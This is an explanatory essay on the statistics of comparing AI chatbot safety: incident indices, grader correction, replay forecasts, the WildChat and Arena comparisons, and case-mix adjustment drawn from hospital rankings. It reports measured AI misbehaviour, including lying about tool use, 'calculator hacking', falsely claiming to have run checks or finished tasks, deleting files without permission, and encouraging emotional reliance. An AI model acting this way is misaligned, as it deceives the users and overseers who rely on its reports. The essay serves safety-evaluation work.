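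Mengesha and colleagues then estimated exposure from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published figures. Conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those the chatbot handled badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share handled badly fell from 60% to a third. Almost all of that fall comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models on difficult conversations. The researchers assumed those grades would hold for every chatbot, so the estimate can't show whether one company's product is safer than another's. They gave a probability of only 58.6% to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

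*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, averaged press incidents, lawsuits, moderation actions, account bans and reports to NCMEC into one index, and built another for usage. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The fall appeared in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources.

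That consistency is less reassuring than it looks because the index mixes harms that happened, alleged harms and harms that a ban prevented. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. In their one comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold in a year while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the figures per message fell by only about 12%.

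*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates these types. It covers 487 events involving AI agents and records how each became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or company disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

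A company that encourages researchers to report flaws will collect entries in the third row, while a company that ignores those researchers may appear in the registry only when something has gone wrong. The first company would have more records, and the second would have a higher share of records involving actual harm. Neither figure measures safety, and Kumar and colleagues say that their registry can't support rankings of companies.

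### Sampling, audits and sensitivity

The most direct remedy is to draw a random sample of all conversations on each product, flagged or not, and have one team grade both samples by the same rules. This requires a lot of reading when harm is rare. For the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000, the team needs about 23,500 conversations per product. At five minutes each, that is nearly 2,000 hours of reading private conversations per product. If harm occurs in 1 conversation per 100,000, the samples need to be a hundred times larger.

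An AI grader is cheaper, but the analyst has to correct for its mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

*true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag. For A's classifier, the calculation is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.99 − 1), which gives the correct 1 per 1,000. But if the analyst took A's specificity to be 99.1% instead of 99%, the result would be 2.3 per 1,000, and at 98.9% it would be negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that at a prevalence of about one in a thousand, the correction becomes meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect.

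Human review can greatly change estimates of how often even common problems occur. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), it cut the estimated share of British police logs with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%.

If people check every flag, specificity no longer matters and the analyst can divide confirmed incidents by sensitivity. That gives 800 / 0.8 for A and 200 / 0.2 for B, or 1,000 each. The sensitivity has to come from an audit of conversations the classifier did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 of these from each product would contain about 2 harmful conversations for A and 8 for B. The 95% range for the total number of harmful conversations would then be roughly 820 to 1,500 for A and 550 to 1,800 for B. These ranges are enough to discredit the fourfold difference in incident counts as a measure of harm, but they overlap too much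 to rank the products.

Developers could publish the audited sensitivity next to their incident counts, so that A isn't punished for finding more of its failures. This takes little extra work once the audit is done, although attackers would also learn how much goes unnoticed. One overall figure can mislead, because a classifier that catches most explicit threats of suicide may miss nearly all cases of emotional dependence, or work badly in Swahili. And if a detector flags nothing, as *Catching One in Five* points out, no correction can recover the true rate from its output.

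Outsiders without access to logs might estimate the number of missing incidents from the overlap between public databases. If one lists 100 incidents, another lists 200 and 50 appear in both, the first has found a quarter of the second's incidents. This suggests that its 100 incidents are also a quarter of the total, which would be 400. The estimate requires the lists to be independent. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, dropped such an estimate because the corpus already contained the lists intended as a check. AI incident databases draw on many of the same news stories, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

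Even perfect grading of every conversation would miss harm that doesn't show in the text. Someone may read a plausible but wrong dose, close the app and take it.

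## Comparing models with the conversation held fixed

An analyst can compare two models without incident records by giving both the same conversation and grading what each writes next. Both models answer the same users, so case mix can't explain a difference in grades. One team grades every reply by the same rules, so reporting habits can't explain it either. But in real use, the earlier part of a conversation is a mediator, because it contains the model's own replies and the user's reactions to them. Holding it fixed gives a direct effect, which excludes any harm that results from the model's earlier replies making the conversation worse.

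Comparing models on the same conversation is legitimate when the question is about the next reply. An engineer who suspects that an update made replies about medication worse needs only this comparison. A developer deciding whether to release a model has few alternatives, because the public hasn't used it yet.

Replaying a conversation also avoids the collider bias that can arise when a regression compares model A's long conversations with model B's. Both models answer the same transcript from the same person, so the user's loneliness is the same in both cases, even if no one has measured it.

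### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI published the largest exercise of this kind in June 2026, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method's five steps.

1. **Sample real conversations.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. Keep everything up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
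2. **Generate the next reply with the new model,** in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour** with an automated audit.
4. **Count the known kinds.** Fix a grading prompt for each category and apply it to the replies. The share that fail is the forecast for the new model's release.
5. **Check the forecast.** After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

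Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked eleven categories of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation, so the rates measure how often replies broke a rule, not how often people came to harm.

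The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how the model had behaved in use, although it had improved the simulation after the release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. When the real rate in those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

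Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. A selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, all per 100,000 replies, shows how much the errors varied.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
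|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was the furthest off, with an observed rate 21 times the predicted rate. It would have been much more accurate to assume that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 did.

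That assumption of no change was generally hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average by the measure the team had chosen in advance. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at those categories favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed. Before a release, nobody knows which categories those will be.

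### Whose conversations, and whose test environment

A forecast can miss because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. It can also miss because the test environment differs from the live product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The ratio of the forecast to the live rate is then a product of two ratios:

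*forecast / live rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / live rate)*

In the first bracket, the model and the test environment are the same, so any difference from 1 comes from the conversations. In the second bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference from 1 comes from the environment.

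The environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold calculator-hacking miss (21 / 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated the test replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed that software.

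Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a shared file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original transcript, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what would be expected from guessing.

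### How much harm travels through earlier turns

Williams and colleagues don't use the language of mediation, but their method can be read as estimating a direct effect at a fixed history. Write *r*(new, old) for the rate of bad replies when the new model answers conversations that people had with the old one. The full change in the rate splits into two parts:

*r(new, new) − r(old, old) = [r(new, old) − r(old, old)] + [r(new, new) − r(new, old)]*

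The first bracket is the direct effect. The second is the indirect effect through the conversations, which arises because the new model's earlier replies change what its users say next. A developer can estimate only the direct effect before release.

Suppose a new model handles heated conversations better than the old one but flatters people more, which makes more conversations heated.

| Conversation so far | Share of messages, old model | Share of messages, new model | Bad replies per 100,000, old model | Bad replies per 100,000, new model |
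|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95% | 85% | 10 | 10 |
| Heated | 5% | 15% | 400 | 200 |

The old model's rate in live use is 29.5 per 100,000. Replaying its conversations with the new model gives 19.5, so the developer expects the rate to fall by a third. After release, the rate instead rises to 38.5, because the direct effect is −10 and the effect through the conversations is +19. The replay correctly measured how the new model answers the old model's users, but not the full effect of the release.

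In OpenAI's data, the second bracket seems to have been moderate. Switching GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.2's conversations to its own changed no category's rate by more than about 2.5 times, and most by less, which is much smaller than an environment error of eight times or more. It isn't negligible, though, because the real change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was also smaller than 2.5 times in most categories. The models may not be the only cause either. GPT-5.2's conversations date from December and January and GPT-5.4's from March, so the users and their subjects may also have changed, which could add to the models' influence or hide it.

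GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came from one company and ran in the same app, and they probably led people into rather similar conversations. Two products from different developers could easily differ more. For example, a homework assistant and a companion app that professes love would lead people into different conversations. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, and OpenAI notes that users may adapt to a new model.

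Because these are rates per reply, both sides of the equation also leave out any harm a model does by keeping people talking longer.

Simulating several turns instead of one might capture some of what is missing, though it didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues. The environment error may have been large enough to hide any improvement, or conversations with these particular models may have developed in similar ways. The method is worth trying again on two products that differ more, especially for harms that build up as safeguards weaken in a long chat. Emotional reliance is an obvious candidate because its forecast was too low by a factor of three, a slightly larger error than the conversations alone could explain in any category.

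### Fifteen models and one set of old chats

Developers can't share private conversations with each other, so comparing models across companies requires a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took 10,000 WildChat prompts and had 15 models from four companies write the next reply. They then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They gave it no list of categories because companies differ on what content they permit.

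All 15 models answered the same people, so none of them could look worse just for attracting users in crisis. This removes one of the main obstacles to comparing safety records. However, the users were volunteers from several years ago, talking to the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

About 67% of the conversations had two user messages or fewer. In those, the model under test could see at most one earlier reply, so there was little history that could have contributed to harm. About 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting. The result is therefore close to a comparison of first replies, which is useful to someone who wants a quick answer to a single question but of little use to the father whose daughter may talk to a chatbot every night for months.

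The history may also favour one company. On Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers, some chats now turn partway through into a contest between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters gave an advantage to models from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier replies, which Arena now corrects for. All the earlier replies in WildChat came from OpenAI's models, so they may have been easier for OpenAI's models to continue. It is unknown whether an advantage in popularity carries over to safety.

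Sheahan and Carroll raise a different worry, that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models by "marking its own homework". They repeated the grading with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed places. But o3 could share the first judge's preference, since OpenAI made both. Their comparison with Petri is better evidence. Petri is an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order matched in 53 of 55 pairs.

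Such close agreement between different tests is a little suspicious. Newer models generally did better on both, so the rankings may agree largely because both follow release dates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may measure general quality, such as a model's tendency to invent facts, more than a propensity for serious misconduct.

OpenAI could check WildChat's forecasts only for its own models. Williams and colleagues found that these forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time and were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were least accurate for agentic behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, which seldom comes up in short chats from 2023. All 15 models answered through APIs, so the ranking doesn't cover the safety features of the companies' consumer apps.

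### Letting each model have its own conversation

Randomisation can keep the users comparable without fixing the conversation history. In Arena's agent mode, where people delegate whole jobs such as writing a program, Arena assigns a model at random to each session and compares how entire sessions turn out. If a model confuses people early on and the session goes wrong as a result, the comparison includes that later failure. It therefore measures the model's total effect, at least within a session. Arena has noticed, for example, that some models cost more than their list price suggests because users need more turns to get what they want.

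In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models over 90,000 real agent sessions. The failures Arena describes include deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. The sessions come from people who chose to use Arena's site, so the data can't show how a companion app affects a lonely teenager.

That autumn, Arena also corrected two other scores for a kind of mistake that hides safety differences elsewhere. Its "steerability" score used to measure only whether a model fixed an error after the user pointed it out, so according to the changelog, a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. If one model makes errors in 2 of 100 sessions and fixes 1, while another makes errors in 20 of 100 and fixes 16, the old method would score them at 50% and 80%, even though the second model leaves four times as many errors unfixed.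 The old score selected on a mediator, which was whether the model made an error. Arena now grades every reply it can judge. It made a similar change to a score for recovering from failed commands, which had ignored sessions with no failures.

### A safety lead and a safety document

When the mediator is something people or agents chose to do, an analyst can't replay it and has to use regression instead. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) knowingly did this in *Aligning AI Teams* to find out how some safety measures work.

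Researchers gave teams of nine AI agents, all running on Claude models, jobs in which a safety goal conflicts with a business goal. In one job, teams wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In the other, they built a news recommender, which scored higher on safety the less misinformation it put in its top 50 articles. Teams usually did worse on safety than a single agent, so the researchers tried several remedies. In one, the managing agent appointed a colleague as safety lead with authority over the whole system. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

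The next table shows each remedy's estimated gain over an ordinary team, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "checking held equal" columns adjust for whether any agent tested the finished program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Remedy | Sepsis, total effect | Sepsis, checking held equal | Recommender, total effect | Recommender, checking held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +0.125 | +0.032 | +0.043 | +0.038 |
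| Safety lead | +0.264 | +0.064 | +0.015 | −0.002 |
| Safety document | +0.152 | +0.144 | +0.053 | +0.053 |

On the recommender, adjusting for checking removes the safety lead's gain and leaves the document's intact. The lead's gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so its disappearance proves little. The sepsis job shows the same pattern with a larger effect. The adjustment removes about three quarters of the lead's gain there and almost none of the document's. A plausible explanation is that a safety lead gets agents to test and repair the program, while a document makes them more cautious as they write it.

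A company deciding whether to appoint a safety lead should use the total effects. Controlling for testing in the sepsis job would have removed most of the benefit from the estimate, because the lead is responsible for making sure somebody tests the program.

The adjusted figures need more caution when used to explain how the remedies work. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the remedies at random but not the checking, and they state that the share they attribute to checking is not causal. For example, with testing and fixing held equal, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 0.176 lower. A bad program gives agents more harm to discover, so discovery is partly a consequence of the quality that the score measures, and presumably doesn't make the program worse. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, though it had to support every label with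 a quotation.

### Length and style in preference rankings

The most familiar deliberate adjustment for a model's own behavior is the length control in chatbot rankings. AlpacaEval, an automated test, has a model answer 805 requests, and a judge (a version of GPT-4) compares each answer with a baseline model's. Judges pick longer answers more often. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed.

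They describe length as an "undesirable mediator" and estimate what would happen if both answers were equally long. Their regression has three terms:

*log-odds of winning = difference between the models + effect of the difference in length + difficulty of the request*

After fitting it, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. With the same instructions, the baseline model's win rate then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

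The method Dubois and colleagues use is statistically very similar to adjusting harm for conversation length, but the latter is usually wrong. They remove the effect of answer length because they regard the judge's bias toward long answers as a measurement error. When a person comes to harm after four hours of conversation, the harm is real, so there is no such error to remove.

Even in rankings, the case for controlling for length is uncertain, because some answers are longer for good reasons. LMSYS's *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a control for an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists, to separate what a model says from how it says it. The ranking changed noticeably, with GPT-4o-mini falling below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call length a confounder, although the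 model itself determines how much it writes. They also concede that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the control removes some real quality. The loss could be greater in a safety test, since a warning or a helpline number also makes an answer longer.

A developer can also exploit the adjustment. If a model cut its answers short whenever it was doing badly, the regression might attribute the poor results to their length and give the model a better score. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length term to prevent this. Other exploits remain. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing the target length of the answers. And if a model never writes answers as short as the baseline's, the "equal length" figure is an extrapolation, as *Anchored Preference Optimization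 and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out.

Style control has nevertheless become standard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled version as the default view of Arena's text ranking in late October 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the control, so readers can choose the comparison they need. But in August 2025 it switched the default for its search ranking to the uncontrolled version, because style affected votes on search answers differently. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends style control to the emotional tone of answers, and acknowledges that a positive tone may go together with real quality.

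A rival ranking controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. That makes sense for comparing the models themselves, but a person choosing between two services will still have to wait for them to load.

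## Fitting the adjustment and reporting the result

An analyst who has chosen the right variables can still over-adjust. Vulnerability that users bring to a chatbot is a confounder, so adjusting for it is correct. But the analyst has to estimate how much harm that vulnerability causes, and may attribute to it some of the harm caused by one developer's poor safety.

### How a confounder can absorb poor safety

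Suppose products A and B each have a million users. Vulnerable people make up 10% of A's users and 50% of B's, and all of them were vulnerable before they signed up.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users harmed | 90 of 900,000 | 150 of 500,000 |
| Vulnerable users harmed | 20 of 100,000 | 300 of 500,000 |
| Harm per 10,000 ordinary users | 1 | 3 |
| Harm per 10,000 vulnerable users | 2 | 6 |
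| Harm per 10,000 users overall | 1.1 | 4.5 |

B is three times as risky as A for both kinds of user. The raw ratio is 4.1 (4.5 / 1.1), which is unfair to B because B has more vulnerable users. A common correction is to calculate an observed-to-expected ratio from the pooled data.

1. **Pool the users and calculate a rate for each group.** Among ordinary users, 240 of 1.4 million came to harm, or 1.71 per 10,000. Among vulnerable users it was 320 of 600,000, or 5.33 per 10,000.
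2. **Apply those rates to each product's users.** This gives 208 expected cases on A and 352 on B.
3. **Divide observed cases by expected cases.** A's ratio is 110 / 208 = 0.53, and B's is 450 / 352 = 1.28.
4. **Compare the two.** B now looks 2.4 times as risky as A (1.28 / 0.53).

The mistake is in the first step. Vulnerability doubles the risk on either product, but it seems to triple the risk in the pooled data because five out of six vulnerable people were using B, the more dangerous product. The analyst therefore expects too many cases on B and attributes some of the harm B causes to its users' vulnerability.

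The remedy is to estimate the effect of vulnerability within each developer's users.

1. **Compare vulnerable and ordinary users of the same product.** The ratio is 2 on A (2 / 1) and 2 on B (6 / 3).
2. **Calculate how much each product's case mix raises its rate.** Relative to a product with only ordinary users, A's case mix multiplies harm by 1.1 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) and B's by 1.5 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2).
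3. **Divide each overall rate by that number.** A's 1.1 becomes 1 and B's 4.5 becomes 3, so B is three times as risky.

In a regression, this means giving each product its own term while estimating the effect of vulnerability:

*log of the harm rate = level for the product + effect of vulnerability*

The pooled method leaves out the product's level, fits the rest, and only then looks at what remains for each product.

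Pooling would favour B even if A served the larger share of vulnerable people. If half of A's users were vulnerable and a tenth of B's, the raw ratio would be 2.2 and the pooled method would give 2.3, still well short of 3. In a linear model, pooling shrinks the gap between products by the share of the variation in vulnerability that lies between them. Pooling doesn't distort the comparison when the products have the same case mix, but no adjustment is needed in that case.

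### The same mistake in schools and hospitals

*Fixed or Random Effects* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in data on 5,130 fifth-grade pupils at 370 American schools. In a pooled regression, each extra point on a scale of household circumstances was associated with a maths score 0.201 points higher. Among pupils at the same school, the difference was 0.157 points. Better-off children tend to go to better schools, so the pooled regression attributes some of the schools' effect to the families.

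Many hospital comparisons use a compromise called a random-effects model, which treats the differences between providers as random draws unrelated to who their patients are. In the school data it gave 0.183. He and colleagues derive a formula for its error, which fades as the number of people per provider grows. The error of the pooled regression does not fade:

*error = r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₂² + s₃²)*

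Here *r* is the correlation between a provider's own effect and the average risk of its patients, *s₁* is the spread of the providers' effects, *s₂* is the spread of their average patient risk, and *s₃* is the spread of risk among patients of the same provider. The formula doesn't include the number of patients. Large AI products have millions of users each, so a random-effects model would probably do little harm in comparing them, while a pooled model would stay wrong however many users there were.

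The choice of model can change a provider's rating. In a study of 179 kidney transplant centres, He and colleagues used five models to rate each centre as better than average, average or worse. Up to 68 centres got a different rating depending on the model. The researchers don't claim to know which ratings are correct.

*Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are correlated* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2019) simulated 200 hospitals of known quality and checked how many each adjustment method placed in the correct fifth of the ranking. All the methods did about equally well when quality and patient risk were unrelated. When the two were correlated in either direction, the pooled and random-effects methods misplaced more hospitals, and adding patients didn't remove the distortion. Estimating risk within hospitals worked best, provided the analyst then subtracted expected from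 observed death rates. Dividing observed by expected rates instead sometimes gave worse results than the pooled method.

Roessler and colleagues mention that patient risk and quality can be correlated because poor care made patients sicker. Within-hospital estimation can't fix that. Suppose A and B each had 100,000 users who were vulnerable when they signed up, and B then made another 400,000 of its users vulnerable. The two products started with the same case mix, so the raw ratio of 4.1 is the right answer. The within-developer figure of 3 would be an over-adjustment, even if it were estimated precisely.

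The method also works only if at least one product has both kinds of user. If A had only ordinary users and B only vulnerable ones, no regression could separate the effect of the product from the effect of vulnerability. The gap between products may also differ by group. Suppose B is 3 times as risky as A for ordinary users. If vulnerability doubles the risk on A but triples it on B, then B is 4.5 times as risky as A for vulnerable users. The analyst should then publish both figures, because a single average would hide the greater danger to vulnerable users.

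### Should hospitals get an allowance for poor patients?

Medicare cuts payments by up to 3% to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that about 80% of hospitals are losing money this way in the current fiscal year, up from 78% the year before. Poor patients return more often, and American hospitals have argued for years about whether Medicare should account for this when it calculates the expected rate. Patients' poverty is a confounder, but adjusting for it may also hide bad care.

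Opponents of adjusting for patients' poverty fear that it would excuse bad treatment. *Reliability of the American Community Survey Estimates of Risk-Adjusted Readmission Rankings* (2019) describes the worry that Medicare would "adjust away" cases in which poor patients face bias or get only the care they can afford. CMS long held this view.

Others fear that penalties punish hospitals for the patients they serve. A patient may be readmitted because nobody at home can help with the medicines, and a fine leaves the hospital with less money to care for similar patients. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* (2022) argues that the penalty formula leaves out risks outside a hospital's control, and cites an estimate that community factors account for roughly 60% of the variation in readmission rates.

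Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams (2015), in *Patient Characteristics and Differences in Hospital Readmission Rates*, tested how much Medicare's standard adjustment missed. They linked Medicare claims to a national survey and examined 29 more patient characteristics, such as wealth, education, memory and difficulty with daily tasks. With the standard adjustment, patients at the fifth of hospitals with the highest readmission rates were 4.41 percentage points more likely to be readmitted than patients at the fifth with the lowest. Adjusting for the extra characteristics as well reduced the gap to 2.29 points. These characteristics therefore accounted for about half of the gap, and the rest could be hospital quality or something the survey didn't cover.

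To avoid repeating the pooling mistake, Barnett and colleagues compared patients at hospitals with similar readmission rates when they tested whether a characteristic predicted readmission. Otherwise, a characteristic could have seemed to raise the risk of readmission merely because patients with it tended to use bad hospitals.

This approach addresses only one of the two objections to adjusting for poverty. If the analyst estimates the effect of poverty by comparing rich and poor patients in the same hospital, a bad hospital doesn't get an allowance for its bad care just because many of its patients are poor. But if most hospitals treat their poor patients worse than their rich ones, the estimated effect of poverty includes that worse treatment, and every hospital gets an allowance for it.

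Hospital comparisons should publish the gap between rich and poor patients as a separate result. *Measuring hospital‐specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities* (2019) calculated this gap after adjusting for illness. Across hospitals, the odds of readmission were 5–9% higher for poor patients, depending on the condition. For pneumonia, the gap ranged from 3.6 percentage points in some hospitals to −0.9 in others, where poor patients did slightly better. That range suggests hospitals have some influence over the gap, although chance and unrecorded differences between patients could also widen it.

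As a compromise, Medicare sets the penalties by grouping hospitals by their share of poor patients and judging each against its own group. According to *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* (2019), this lowered the share of hospitals penalized from 79.07% to 75.04%, and hospitals with the most poor patients benefited most. But if hospitals in poor areas really are worse on average, comparing them only with one another hides the difference. Judging companion apps only against other companion apps would have the same flaw.

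Lipska and colleagues considered adjustment one variable at a time for their measure of how often chronically ill patients enter hospital. With advice from clinicians and patients, CMS chose to adjust for living in a deprived area and for a shortage of specialists nearby, since a doctor can change neither. It didn't adjust for a patient's own poverty, partly because good care may be able to offset that risk, and partly because a separate bonus already went to doctors with many poor patients. The decision had a modest effect. Poor patients had 44% more admissions before any adjustment, but only 10% more after adjusting for illness, age and the two area factors. Adding poverty to the model would have moved 14.4% of clinicians by one tenth of the ranking and almost nobody further.

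Suppose every chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. If two chatbots' users differ in how well they write English, an analyst comparing the chatbots' safety records should adjust for that difference. But the adjustment treats the extra harm to people who write in broken English as normal, so the analyst should also publish how large that extra harm is for each chatbot.

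### Too little adjustment

Raw rates can be just as unfair as over-adjusted ones. In the invented example, the raw ratio of 4.1 overstates B's danger by more than a third. *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients* (2023) reports that in simulations, inadequate adjustment for case mix reduced the ability to identify truly worse providers by more than 30% on average, about as much as choosing the wrong kind of model did.

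Adjustment can also leave bias in place because the analyst measured the confounder badly. Suppose a classifier recognises only half of the vulnerable users on each product and labels the rest as ordinary. Among the users it flags, B looks 3 times as risky, which is correct. Among everyone else, B looks 3.8 times as risky, because B has far more vulnerable users hidden in that group. The combined estimate is about 3.7, so the adjustment has removed less than half of the bias.

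Raw rates also give developers a reason to avoid the people who most need a safe product. If A closed the accounts of its vulnerable users, its rate would fall from 1.1 to 1 per 10,000, although its replies would be no better. If those 100,000 people then moved to B, 60 of them would come to harm instead of 20.

B would gain even more, since turning away its 500,000 vulnerable users would cut its rate by a third, from 4.5 to 3. The effect on those users depends on where they go. If they moved to A, 100 of them would come to harm instead of 300. If they had no chatbot to talk to and their risk rose to 10 per 10,000, 500 would come to harm. B's raw rate would improve in either case. The case-mix-adjusted ratio would stay at 3, so neither developer can improve it by choosing its users.

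This prediction is based on incentives, and researchers have not measured the behaviour at AI companies. Avoidance would also be hard to recognise, because a developer can describe it as caution. The developer might raise the minimum age, end any conversation that mentions self-harm, or ban people after a crisis, and some of these steps may protect people. A regulator could check by asking each developer how many people its product turned away and following what happened to a sample of them.

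### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

Analysts cannot measure everything that makes people vulnerable, but they can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose the analyst has the correct ratio of 3 but no data on loneliness, and B's developer says that its users are lonelier. Let *k* be the number of times loneliness multiplies the risk of harm, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of lonely people on A and B among users who are otherwise alike. If the products were equally safe, loneliness alone would produce a ratio of

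*(1 + b(k − 1)) / (1 + a(k − 1))*

Dividing 3 by this number gives the ratio that remains after allowing for loneliness. In the table, 20% of A's users are lonely.

| Lonely users on B | Loneliness doubles risk | Risk is 5 times as high | Risk is 10 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The difference disappears only under the most extreme combination. B's developer would have to show that four fifths of its users are lonely, compared with a fifth of A's, and that lonely people face ten times the risk.

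Epidemiologists often summarise such a table in one figure, the E-value. For a ratio *R* above 1, it is

*E = R + √(R × (R − 1))*

With *R* = 3, the E-value is 5.4. A single unmeasured trait that was 5.4 times as common among B's users, and that raised the risk 5.4-fold, would be just strong enough to explain the whole difference. If one of those two ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. If *R* were 1.2, the E-value would be only 1.7, and many ordinary differences between users could explain the result.

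The number is hard to interpret without a comparison. Known vulnerability was five times as common on B and doubled the risk, yet adjusting for it lowered the ratio only from 4.1 to 3. A missing trait would have to lower the ratio much more than that to explain the rest. Missing traits could still matter, though, since adjusting for the 29 extra characteristics in the hospital data halved the gap that remained after Medicare's adjustment.

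Missing confounders can also hide a difference. If A had the lonelier users, the true ratio would be above 3. A high E-value does not protect against other errors. If B's developer searches harder for incidents, a ratio of 3 could arise without confounding.

### Designs that need less adjustment

Some ways of collecting data avoid most of these problems, and the best is a randomised test. A developer could give break reminders to a random half of its new users and count harm in both halves. Apart from chance differences, the halves will be alike in loneliness and everything else, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for any of it. The comparison must include everyone in each half, because dropping people who never saw a reminder would bring back the selection that randomisation removed.

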